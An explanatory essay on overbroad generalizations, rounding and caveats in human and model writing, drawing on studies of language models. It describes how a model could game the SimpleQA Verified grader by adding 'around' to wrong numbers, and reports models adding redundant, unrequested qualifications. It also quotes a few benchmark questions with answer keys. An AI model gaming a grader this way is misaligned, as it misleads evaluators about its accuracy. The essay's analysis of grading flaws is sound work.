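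The paper's results give this objection some support. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models by type of change, and for each model, the number of summaries that overgeneralized equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. This is partly a matter of definition, since generics are also in the present tense, but it means that a very small edit can count as an overgeneralization. For example, one abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated" instead, a change that would leave few readers with a different belief.

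Whether the wording misleads people depends on how they read it, which Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested directly. They took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each in three ways:

- as a generic ("statins reduce the risk")
- in the past tense ("statins reduced the risk")
- with a hedge ("statins might reduce the risk", or "the study suggests that statins reduce the risk")

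The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or medicine. Each saw only one version of a finding and rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate runs each.

Laypeople took generics to apply more widely than specialists did. On the five-point scale, psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower than laypeople, and medical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. Other scientists, such as engineers, did not differ significantly from laypeople, but there were only 20 of them. Peters and colleagues think that knowledge of the particular field makes people cautious, rather than scientific training in general.

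This weakens the case for letting summaries generalize. A psychologist who reads "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages self-disclosure" may mentally add "in the groups that someone has tested", but lay readers, for whom summaries drop such limits, are less likely to. The gap is modest, though, and the study didn't measure how widely each finding applies, so it can't show that the laypeople were wrong. Most of them also had a university degree, and the gap might be larger or smaller for readers with less education.

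The results also cast doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers make models summarize findings in the past tense. Laypeople read the past-tense versions almost as broadly as the generics, while specialists read them much more narrowly. So changing "reduces" to "reduced" mostly helps specialists, who were already careful. Saying which patients were studied might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

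A more limited claim also doesn't have to sound weaker. Participants overall found past-tense versions slightly more credible than generics, and hedged versions less credible than generics. When asked how to report a typical finding, 64% of the people who made a choice preferred "this study suggests", and only 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time. One of its answers recommended the generic as "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use", which is close to Grawitch's argument.

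### Why weak evidence can support a strong generic

Older research helps explain why a writer might find a generic acceptable while a reader takes too much from it. In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman published experiments with sentences about made-up animals. People who read a sentence such as "Morseths have silver fur" assumed that nearly all morseths had it. But when people were told what share of the animals had a feature, they often judged the generic true even if the share was as low as 10%. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) point out that this mismatch could help stereotypes spread.

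A claim can therefore become broader without anyone saying something they consider false. Suppose a writer reads about a few English wives whose husbands took control of their land, and concludes that "medieval women could not own property" is a fair description. A reader then assumes this was true of nearly every woman in medieval Europe, and may repeat that broader claim in another article. This example only illustrates how the effect might work, because claims about animals with silver fur are not closely comparable to claims about medieval law.

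Some psychologists think that people also accept generics more readily when the feature is important to them, especially if it is harmful. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* uses the example "sharks bite swimmers", which most people accept although very few sharks ever bite anyone. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed in three experiments that danger makes a generic more acceptable, but they think earlier work may have overestimated the effect. This effect probably influences claims about drug risks more than claims about land law.

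### Whether newer models do the same

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment on the models of 2026. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He used a single article and calls the result anecdotal.

A different experiment suggests that some newer models make the opposite mistake. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened or narrowed 15% of the claims. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, weakened or narrowed 38% and explicitly withdrew another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed only 12%.

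The wording of the request made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it had for peer review. It therefore narrowed its claims when asked for accuracy, unlike most models in the 2025 study, which broadened theirs. But revising a paragraph about computer science differs from summarizing a medical trial, and GPT-6 Astra might still leave the patients' ages out of a summary.

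The evidence from published writing is also unclear. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. Language models could have caused this by removing cautious wording, but authors' own style could also have changed. Removing such words also doesn't necessarily make a claim cover more people or places.

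### What tests of historical knowledge measure

The main evidence on history comes from tests of models' historical knowledge. In 2024 Jakob Hauser and colleagues published HiST-LLM, which draws on the Seshat databank, a large collection of expert-coded facts about past societies. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, HiST-LLM contains 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A typical question asks whether some feature was present or absent in a particular society at a particular time, and whether the evidence is direct or inferred. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%, where guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, so its score is no guide to current models.

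*Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) notes that results on HiST-LLM varied considerably between regions and periods, and that on HiBenchLLM, a 2025 successor, models did worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, including France. This unevenness could plausibly lead to overbroad claims. For example, a model that knows English law much better than Castilian law may present the English rule as the general medieval rule.

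More recent tests use harder questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* sets models open-ended tasks from the Polish school-leaving exam and compares their marks with those of real candidates. In April 2026, Gao, Wang and colleagues reported in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* that even the best of 18 models struggled with complex research questions in a test built around the Chinese imperial examinations. Stronger models have come out since. In June, *Reasoning4Sciences* reported that nobody had systematically tested how well models designed for step-by-step reasoning handle history.

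None of these tests measures how often models make overbroad claims about history, and no other study seems to have done so directly. HiST-LLM is poorly suited to this because each question already specifies the society and the date. A model could answer every question about English widows correctly and still tell a user who asks a loose question that medieval women owned nothing. A direct test would ask loose questions, such as "What rights did medieval women have?", and have historians mark each generalization in the answers as too broad, too narrow or about right. So far, the evidence that models overgeneralize about history consists of examples and a comparison with medicine.

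### How to narrow a claim

A writer, or a model checking its own draft, can repair a broad claim in four steps:

1. Find the quantifier that the sentence implies.
2. Ask which groups, places and dates the evidence covers.
3. Look for the best-known counterexample.
4. Narrow the subject, or change the quantifier.

In "Medieval women could not own property", the words "could not" suggest that no woman could, anywhere in Europe, for about a thousand years.

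The second step takes the most work. The property rights of medieval women depended heavily on whether they were married and where they lived:

| Women | Place | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried women | England | Could own, buy and sell land, but usually inherited it only if they had no brothers |
| Widows | England | Could own land, and usually held a third of their late husband's land for life |
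| Wives | England | Husband controlled their land and owned their movable goods |
| Wives | Castile | Kept what they had inherited, and owned half of what the couple gained during the marriage |
| Wives | Cairo, under Islamic law | Kept their own property separate from their husband's |

The table also simplifies the law. In London, for example, a married woman who ran her own business could trade as if she were single. The table still shows that the original sentence fits only the English wives, and that it doesn't fit them perfectly.

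A well-known counterexample is Eleanor of Aquitaine, who inherited a large part of what is now France in 1137, a few months before her first marriage. Her case alone doesn't prove much, since rulers often escape rules that bind everyone else. The next step is to check whether she represents a larger group, and here she does. Magna Carta promised in 1215 that a widow would receive her inheritance promptly when her husband died, and the deeds of Maud Brewes and the Nottinghamshire widow Joanna show women of much lower rank disposing of shops and land.

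The kind of counterexample decides the repair. George Washington is a single exception to the claim about presidents, so a writer can name him and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Widows and unmarried women are whole groups, and nobody can deal with them by adding "except Joanna". The sentence needs a narrower subject:

> In late medieval England, a husband controlled his wife's property, but widows and single women could own land.

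This is three times as long as the original, and it specifies who, where and roughly when. The verb matters too, since "Wives could not own property" would also be almost true but false. A wife regained land she had inherited if her husband died first.

A quicker repair is to add one word:

> Medieval women generally could not own property.

This looks more careful but gives the reader almost no new information. It leaves out who the exceptions were, and it replaces a clearly false claim with one about proportions that the writer hasn't checked. The volunteer sorting deeds from forgeries would still be suspicious of a deed in a widow's name, but would know from the longer sentence that such a deed is quite normal. A good test of any repair is whether the reader can use the new sentence to judge a case it doesn't mention.

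"Many medieval women could not own property" is a little better because it is true and doesn't imply that this applied to most women. It suits a writer who has little space or doesn't know the details. But it fails the same test because it doesn't identify which women.

Models add empty qualifications too. Liao and colleagues found claims restricted to "the evaluated settings" with no description of those settings. They also had two doctoral students check 60 qualifications added by models against the full papers. The students agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. In a separate test, four readers found GPT-6 Astra's more defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones. "Add more qualifications" is therefore a poor instruction for a model. It is probably better to ask the model to "say which patients, where and for how long", though nobody seems to have tested this.

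The same steps work on the summary of the diabetes trial. "Dulaglutide is effective" implies that it works for young patients in general, at any dose and for as long as they take it. The evidence covers a weekly dose, a comparison with a placebo, and 26 weeks. A search for counterexamples would mean looking for other trials, but a writer who is only summarizing this one can skip that step by making the trial the subject:

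> In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes.

That is only two words longer than Llama's version, and a lay reader will probably find it easier because it uses "controlled blood sugar" instead of "improving glycaemic control". A summary can use simpler words without making a broader claim.

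## Rounded numbers and how much error to allow

Writers usually simplify numbers by rounding them. Few readers lose anything if "2,111,578 visitors" becomes "about 2.1 million". But rounding can change what a reader concludes, and too many digits can make a number seem more precisely measured than it was. How much error to allow depends partly on how people understand round numbers, which linguists still argue about.

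### What readers take a round number to mean

A road sign near Zurich airport gives the distance to a stop sign as 103 metres. Visitors find this absurdly precise, but they wouldn't find 100 metres odd. Krifka (2007) explains the difference in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* by considering what else the speaker could have said.

Krifka assumes that speakers prefer short, simple expressions. If someone reports a count as "thirty-eight", the hearer concludes that she means exactly 38, because "forty" is shorter and would have done just as well for a rough count. If she says "forty", she could mean exactly 40 or anything from about 36 to 44. A hearer who knows nothing else about the count should assume the rough meaning, because the count is more likely to be somewhere in that range than to be exactly 40.

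The length of the words is only part of why some numbers sound approximate. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds less exact, because people divide hours into quarters. Context can also make a round number exact. Someone who offers a car for a thousand euros won't accept 980 just because a thousand is a round number.

Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, agree that speakers often round but doubt that hearers allow for it. In one experiment, a speaker said that there were 30 marbles in a bowl when there were 33. People were more likely to call this a reasonable description than to say the same of "32" for 35 marbles. But when the researchers asked a different group whether the speaker was right, only 15% said yes to an error of three, and people accepted round numbers little more often than unrounded ones. In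 another experiment, 37% of people agreed that a speaker who gave a plain number meant "close to" that number, compared with 87% when the speaker added "about".

Participants in these experiments had no hint of why anyone wanted to know the number, and the numbers were all counts of objects. People may be more tolerant of rounded measurements. Katzir and Ariel mention a 2022 study in which 35 to 45% of participants accepted a figure such as 200 as right when the measured value was 207.06. So the zeros in "300,000 km per second" probably signal rounding to some readers, but a writer can't rely on them, and adding "about" works much better.

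### How models read numbers

Language models seem to take numbers more literally than people do. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, told three models that someone had bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop and said it cost, for example, $50 or $51. The models then estimated how likely various true prices were. People who had done the same task were slightly more inclined to read unrounded prices as exact than round ones, while the models had a strong bias in the opposite direction. The models' estimates of typical prices closely matched people's, so the difference wasn't due to ignorance of what things cost.

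Those models are now old, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer ones in *CogGym*. They measured agreement with the original participants on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A new group of 30 people scored 0.79, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.39. In one scenario, Fred says his new laptop cost $51. People gave this price only about a 19% chance of being literally correct, presumably because laptops cost more, while Gemini gave it 100% in every run. Wu and colleagues picked this scenario because the models did badly on it, and the scenario is more about an implausible price than about rounding.

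A model that reads a rounded number literally could overstate its precision when reusing it. For example, a model that takes "100 km" on a web page to mean exactly 100 km might convert it to 62.137 miles. Neither study tested how models write numbers, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

### Rounding too much and too little

Rounding does the most damage when it moves a number across an important threshold. If 49.6% of members vote for a motion that needs a majority, the motion fails, but a report that "half" of them supported it suggests a tie. A patient with a body mass index of 29.7 is just below the usual obesity threshold of 30, but rounding to the nearest whole number would make the patient count as obese.

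*Rounding error changes Parliament makeup* (Weber-Wulff, 1992) describes an April 1992 election in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where a party needed at least 5% of the vote to enter parliament. The Greens had 4.97%, but the software printed percentages to one decimal place, so the published result was 5.0%. When someone noticed the error, the Greens lost their seats and the Social Democrats gained a majority.

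The opposite fault is false exactness, where a number has more digits than the evidence supports. In the talk *Approximation as Strategic Communication*, Krifka (2007) recalled a sign in an American national park that gave the distance to Eagle Pass as "7 miles (11.265 kilometers)". The conversion is correct, but whoever wrote "7 miles" had probably rounded to the nearest mile. The distance could then be anything from about 10.5 to 12.1 km, so "11 kilometers" would have been better.

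Exact-sounding numbers also make a good impression. In an experiment from *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026), 371 people read short dialogues and rated the speakers. In one dialogue, Jamie says that a bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500". People rated speakers who left out "about" as more competent, knowledgeable and helpful, but also more pedantic. The advantage in competence was larger when the situation called for precision, as in an insurance claim. Mühlenbernd put the same questions to three models, and their ratings all showed effects in the same direction as people's, but often larger.

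The experiment didn't test whether people still prefer an exact number when the speaker has no basis for it. But it suggests that human or model graders who can't check a figure may favour the answer that looks less approximate.

### How SimpleQA Verified grades numbers

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that cuts its 4,326 questions to 1,000 and changes how much error it allows in numerical answers. A grading model compares each answer with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

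The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure in the key, so the tolerance depended on how someone had happened to write the key. If the key was "120k", any number that rounds to 120k would be correct, which allows an error of about 4%, but if the key was 8,282, only that exact number would be correct.

Haas and colleagues dropped that instruction and wrote an acceptable range next to each number in the key. The key for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, for example, became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". They chose the width of each range by sorting 201 questions into four classes:

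| Kind of answer | Error allowed | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 (44%) |
| Medium quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 (42%) |
| Large quantities, roughly over 10,000 | About 5% | 12 (6%) |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | No range | 16 (8%) |

The ranges raised the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, with no change to the model or to the 1,073 questions, which made up an intermediate version of the test. F1 combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Gemini attempts nearly every question, so the two shares are almost equal, and the increase amounts to about 20 more correct answers. The 1.9-point increase is larger than some differences between models in the final ranking, where only 0.4 points separate GPT-5 from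 o3, an older OpenAI model.

Haas and colleagues give four examples of answers that went from incorrect to correct:

| Question | Key | Model's answer | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Volunteers in 2019 | 8,282 | 8,333 | 8,199 to 8,365 |
| Visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 | 2,111,578 | 2,111,532 | 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 |
| P. N. Bhagwati's time as Chief Justice of India | 1 year, 161 days | 1 year, 162 days | 1 year, 160 to 162 days |
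| Length of the Cape Town Cycle Tour in 1989 | 105 km | 103 km | 103 to 107 km |

The new mark for Bhagwati's tenure is clearly fairer, because the answer depends on whether one counts both the first and the last day. The new mark for the cycle race is more doubtful, because the model's answer of 103 km is 1.9% too low and the margin for medium quantities is supposed to be about 1%. Its answer also included the claim that the organizers had shortened the race because of extreme heat. The grader ignores such additions unless they contradict the key, so the model gets full credit whether or not the explanation is true.

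### What the ranges let through

The question about Edinburgh Castle asked for "the exact number" of visitors. The model replied that the exact number, according to official figures, was 2,111,532. That claim is false, because the official figure is 46 higher. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who wants to know how busy the castle is, but a journalist might well print the model's number as exact. The accepted range is so wide that "exactly 2,200,000" would also pass, with an error of more than 88,000.

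Part of the problem is that the scheme mostly bases the tolerance on the size of the number. Taken literally, it allows an error of 99 on a figure of 9,900 but 505 on a figure of 10,100. Percentages make even less sense for coordinates, which Haas and colleagues list among the medium quantities. One question is about the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, which is about 33.77 degrees. An error of 1% would put the city more than 35 km from its true position, while a city on the Greenwich meridian would have no margin. The range in the key is much narrower than 1%, so someone seems to have sensibly departed from the scheme.

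It would be better to base the allowed error on the reasons two competent people might give different numbers. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, does this. One question has a correct answer of 1,374,915 cells and allows an error of 50, because analysts can reasonably apply their filters in a different order. That is less than 0.004%, for a number that SimpleQA Verified would put in its 5% class. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) allows 5% but converts units first, so a correct answer in grams still passes when the answer key is in kilograms.

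Even a carefully chosen tolerance can hide mistakes. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, based its tolerances on how much the answers moved when the inputs changed by up to 0.05%. The tolerance was 1% for most kinds of question. The paper also calculated the answers that 97 known mistakes would produce. In the hardest questions on calibrating radiotherapy beams, leaving out either of two required corrections never moved the answer outside the tolerance. To catch mistakes like these, a grader has to check the working as well as the result.

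The grading instructions have a different gap in how they treat approximate answers. In their example, a paper has 120,000 citations and the acceptable range is 118,000 to 122,000. An answer of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the key. The instructions also say that a hedged answer is incorrect if it commits to something false, so "I think it's 100k" should be marked incorrect, while "around 100k" is not.

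Adding "around" to wrong numbers could raise a model's score. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 50 right, for an F1 score of 50. If it adds "around" to ten of its wrong numbers and the grader treats them as not attempted, its score rises to 52.6. The instructions don't cover how to mark "around 120k", but a grader would probably accept it, in which case a model could add "around" to every number without lowering its score.

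The remedy is to decide how much error "around" allows. In one of Krifka's illustrations, an approximate "one hundred" covers 90 to 110. By that standard, "around 100k" covers 90,000 to 110,000, so it is wrong for a paper with 120,000 citations. "More than 50k", which also counts as not attempted, is true of that paper but much less specific. Whether to give a less specific answer when unsure is a separate choice that also arises with dates and places.

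### Whether to score the claimed exactness

There is a good case for scoring only the number. SimpleQA Verified tests a model's recall, and a model that gives 2,111,532 has clearly recalled something. Grading the wording too would probably make graders disagree more often and make it harder to tell whether a low score came from poor recall or imprecise wording.

People who use an answer rely on its wording. *TabVer* (2024), a method for checking claims against tables, can accept a claim of 100 in ordinary prose when the table gives 101, but reject it where the context demands exactness, as in a scientific article. A grader can apply the same idea to the wording of a single answer.

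It seems best to score both but keep the marks separate. For a question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, they might look like this:

| Answer | Is the number close enough? | Does the wording fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,111,578 | Yes | Yes |
| About 2.1 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2,111,532 | Yes | No |
| Exactly 2.2 million | Yes | No |
| About 1.5 million | No | No |

The third answer has seven digits and no "about". Krifka and his critics agree that people take such a number as exact, so a grader can treat it as claiming to be exact even without the word "exactly". If the question had asked for the exact number, "about 2.1 million" would be true but incomplete, and the grader should mark it as incomplete rather than false.

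A test of memory can use the first mark alone, but anyone grading answers for publication needs both, because an editor who sees only "correct" has no reason to check the last few digits.

### Choosing the rounding

The following steps apply both to a writer and to a model checking its own draft:

1. **Start from the decision.** Ask what the reader will do with the number and how large an error would change it. Someone choosing a quiet day to visit a castle needs less detail than someone checking its accounts.
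2. **Check thresholds and comparisons.** If rounding moves the number onto or across a threshold, keep another digit or say which side it is on. "Just under half" works for 49.6%. Rounding can also distort a comparison: infection rates of 2.4% and 2.6% become 2% and 3%, which makes the second hospital look 50% worse when the difference is about 8%.
3. **Round once, at the end.** Keep the extra digits during the calculation, even if the reader will never see them.
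4. **Keep the date and the unit.** "About 2.1 million visitors" is of little use without "in 2018". When converting units, go back to the unrounded figure if there is one.
5. **Mark the approximation.** Write "about", "just under" or "more than", and drop the digits that the word makes meaningless. "About 2,111,578" tells the reader two different things.

The third step is easy to neglect because each small error looks harmless. *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985) recounts a newspaper report that the Vancouver Stock Exchange's index was 574.081 points too low after 22 months, when it should have stood at 1,098.892. At each update, the exchange cut off the last decimal place instead of rounding it. Each cut lowered the index by less than a thousandth of a point, but the errors added up because they were all in the same direction.

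Ordinary rounding can also lead to a wrong answer within a few steps. Suppose a town library has €2,500 a year to spend on text-message reminders and asks a model whether that is enough. The library has 1,460 borrowers, who each get an average of 2.6 reminders a month, at €0.046 per reminder.

| Step | Rounding at the end | Rounding at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,460 | 1,500 |
| Reminders per borrower each month | 2.6 | 3 |
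| Reminders a month | 3,796 | 4,500 |
| Reminders a year | 45,552 | 54,000 |
| Price per reminder | €0.046 | €0.05 |
| Cost a year | €2,095.39 | €2,700 |

The second calculation is 29% too high and would lead the library to turn down a service it can afford. All three inputs happened to be rounded up, so the errors compounded.

The model shouldn't report €2,095.39 either. The average of 2.6 reminders is rounded, and the true value could be anything from 2.55 to 2.65, which puts the cost between about €2,055 and €2,136. A good answer would be "About €2,100 a year at the current price, so €2,500 is enough."

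## Rare exceptions and which of them to mention

A rounded number is slightly wrong for everyone who reads it. A rule with a rare exception is right for nearly everyone and badly wrong for a few people, and the writer usually doesn't know who they are. Such rules turn up in most subjects:

| Statement | Exception |
|---|---|
| Use "an" before a word that begins with a vowel | "A university", because the word starts with a "y" sound |
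| A contract doesn't have to be in writing | In England, a contract to sell land does |
| To average a list of numbers in Python, use `sum(xs) / len(xs)` | An empty list stops the program with an error |
| You can take ibuprofen for a headache | It can cause bleeding in people with a stomach ulcer |
| Every US president has lived in the White House | George Washington |

An answer that listed every exception to every rule would be too long for most people to finish. Which exceptions to mention depends on the point of the sentence, who is likely to read it, and what happens to a reader who is an exception.

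### Exceptions that refute the point

Suppose a guidebook says, "Every US president has lived in the White House, so it has been the home of presidents for more than two centuries." George Washington never lived there, but that doesn't affect the conclusion. If the guidebook instead concluded, "so the building is as old as the presidency", Washington's case would show that the conclusion is false.

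A simple test of whether an exception matters is to add it to the sentence and see whether the conclusion still follows. If the claim is that every president has lived in the White House, adding "except Washington" doesn't affect the conclusion that it has been the home of presidents for more than two centuries, but it does undermine the conclusion that the building is as old as the presidency.

Whether an exception is worth mentioning depends on the conversation. "A contract doesn't have to be in writing" is a good answer for someone who has agreed aloud to paint a neighbour's fence, but someone who has shaken hands on the sale of an English cottage needs to hear about the exception for land. The Python formula is fine for a teacher averaging one set of marks, but not for a user who asked for a function that works on any list.

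When an exception refutes the point, the writer has to change the conclusion rather than just add a caveat. The buyer of the cottage needs to read "Your agreement isn't binding until you both sign a written contract", and might well miss the problem in "Contracts don't have to be in writing, with some exceptions." If the point still holds despite the exception, the writer only has to decide whether the exception is worth the reader's time.

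### When a caveat is worth reading

The comparison that decides how exact a claim should be also works for caveats. Mention an exception when

chance that it applies to the reader × loss if it goes unmentioned > cost of reading it.

Suppose an exception affects one reader in 200 and the caveat takes 3 seconds to read. The 200 readers spend 10 minutes on it in total, so it is worth including if the affected reader would otherwise lose more time than that. A beginner who has never seen Python's error message might take half an hour to trace it to an empty list, so a tutorial should mention the exception. An experienced programmer would recognize the problem within a minute and doesn't need the warning.

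*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) applies the same reasoning to computer security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, following the advice against it should take each user less than a second a day. Otherwise the advice takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Some readers will skip or ignore a caveat, so the loss should include only what the caveat would prevent. If half the affected readers would do so, the break-even loss in the illustration doubles to 20 minutes.

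The answer changes when the loss is an injury. Suppose only one reader in 10,000 has an ulcer that ibuprofen would make bleed. A three-second warning then takes a little over eight hours of total reading time for each person it could help. A bleeding ulcer can easily mean several days in hospital, so the warning is worth including even without counting the pain or the danger.

Taken literally, though, the rule allows far too many warnings about remote dangers. If a death takes away 40 years of life, a three-second warning would be worth reading even at odds of one in 400 million, and an answer about a common drug could include hundreds of such warnings. The calculation goes wrong because it treats every caveat as the same fixed burden, when in practice a long list makes people less likely to read any of them. Herley similarly argues that, beyond some limit of effort, users can take on new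 advice only by dropping old advice. It is safer to rank the possible caveats by chance times loss and keep the top few.

Often the user has already revealed which case they are in. If someone writes "I'm seven months pregnant, can I take ibuprofen?", the exception for late pregnancy applies, so the first sentence of the answer should be "No, not unless your doctor tells you to." If the user is a man, the exception doesn't apply and the warning about pregnancy should be left out. Code can also reveal the case. If a program takes its list from a web form that people can leave blank, an empty list is no longer a rare exception.

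A short question can replace several caveats. "Do you have any medical conditions, or take any other medicines?" takes a few seconds to answer and covers more cases than most people would read in a list. But a question delays everyone, and some users will leave without answering it. Asking works best when there are many exceptions and they lead to different advice. The Washington exception is better stated outright, because "except Washington" is shorter than any question about him.

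Changing the quantifier adds even less reading time. "Nearly every US president has lived in the White House" has one extra word, which takes about a quarter of a second to read. If the exception affects one reader in 200, the word is worth adding when leaving it out would lose that reader more than 50 seconds. But "nearly", like "generally" in the sentence about medieval women, doesn't identify the exception. That hardly matters to a tourist, but "Ibuprofen is safe for nearly everyone" doesn't help a person with an ulcer, who will probably assume that "nearly everyone" includes them.

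With code, the writer can sometimes remove the exception. A function that averages a list can check whether the list is empty and return a clear message, so users read about the problem only if they hit it. Returning zero would be worse than the original error, because a user could mistake it for a real average.

### Whether models leave out exceptions that matter

To apply the rule, a model first has to think of the exception. Much of the research on this uses generics, such as "birds fly", which can be true despite exceptions, in ways that linguists have found hard to systematize. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway and colleagues (2022) built a system that took 653 generics and produced 18,859 examples, some fitting the generic and some exceptions to it. For "bleaches may be used to whiten the teeth", one exception was that nobody should use a bottle of liquid bleach. For a generic about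 guns and hunting, one was that people can use semiautomatics for target practice. Mentioning the exception about bleach could prevent a serious injury, while the one about guns would interest almost nobody, so a model also has to judge which exceptions to mention.

Models can also lose track of exceptions when they reason. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies, one of them by Allaway, in which models stretched generics into universal claims and struggled with the exceptions. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) reports somewhat better results for seven models. Given an exception, the models treated the generic much as people do, but their judgments became inconsistent when the researchers added examples that were unrelated to the generic or even supported it.

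People accept a generic more readily when it describes a danger, as in "sharks bite swimmers". Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models, including two recent reasoning models, to rate how acceptable various generics were. The models could tell which properties were striking or dangerous, but this had almost no effect on their ratings. Ignoring danger may be sensible when judging whether a sentence is true, but it would be a problem if a model also did so when choosing caveats, because an exception's danger is often the best reason to mention it. None of this work tests whether models mention an exception to a reader who needs it.

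Medical answers provide more direct evidence, although the best-known result is easy to misread. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, and in an average of 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

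The researchers counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They didn't count advice to see a doctor, and an answer that correctly warned against combining two drugs would have counted as having no disclaimer. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health, put them in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where specific exceptions matter a lot. The study therefore shows that a standard disclaimer has largely disappeared, but not whether patients now miss more of the exceptions that apply to them.

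In mental health, models seem to mostly include the warnings that matter, even though they rarely give general disclaimers. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 invented cases. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. But of the 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit, or a statement that other treatments come first. Of the 293 answers that mentioned antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 291 limited them to patients who needed something added to their main treatment.

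These counts come from keyword searches, so they don't show whether each condition was correct or clear enough to act on. Clinicians who asked tended to get doses and durations, while patients and their families got vaguer warnings, such as that dependence develops quickly. Patients are less able than clinicians to turn such a warning into a number of weeks.

Models may be worse at recommending everything a doctor should do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, depending on the model, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. An omission here means leaving out an appropriate action, such as ordering a test, so most of these wouldn't count as missing caveats. But the result is a good argument against shortening medical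 answers indiscriminately. Prompting general-purpose models to be complete improved their scores, while the same kind of prompt made specialized clinical tools worse.

### What standard warnings do to readers

Many chatbots display the same warning with every answer. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested one that ChatGPT used: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In an experiment with 603 Americans, some participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, with or without this warning at the end. The warning had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on how much they relied on the article's claims. A 174-word explanation of why AI makes errors lowered general trust in AI, but participants relied on the article just as much. In a second experiment,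 correcting the article's claims reduced its influence.

This suggests that a warning has to be about the content, because people who distrust a source in general may still believe what they have just read from it. But the experiment used a persuasive article on a political topic, and people might respond differently to an answer about their own health.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found one case where a standard warning helped. They gave 400 people two logic problems from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered alone, saw correct or incorrect advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice at the end of it. They were better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic problems, but not on the jars, perhaps because people can't check a count that includes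 hidden beans.

Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since people who remember a message don't have to read it again. But research on security warning design has found that people may also ignore new warnings that look like familiar ones, which is a greater worry. If so, a standard warning at the end of every answer could teach readers to skip an important caveat that later appears in the same place.

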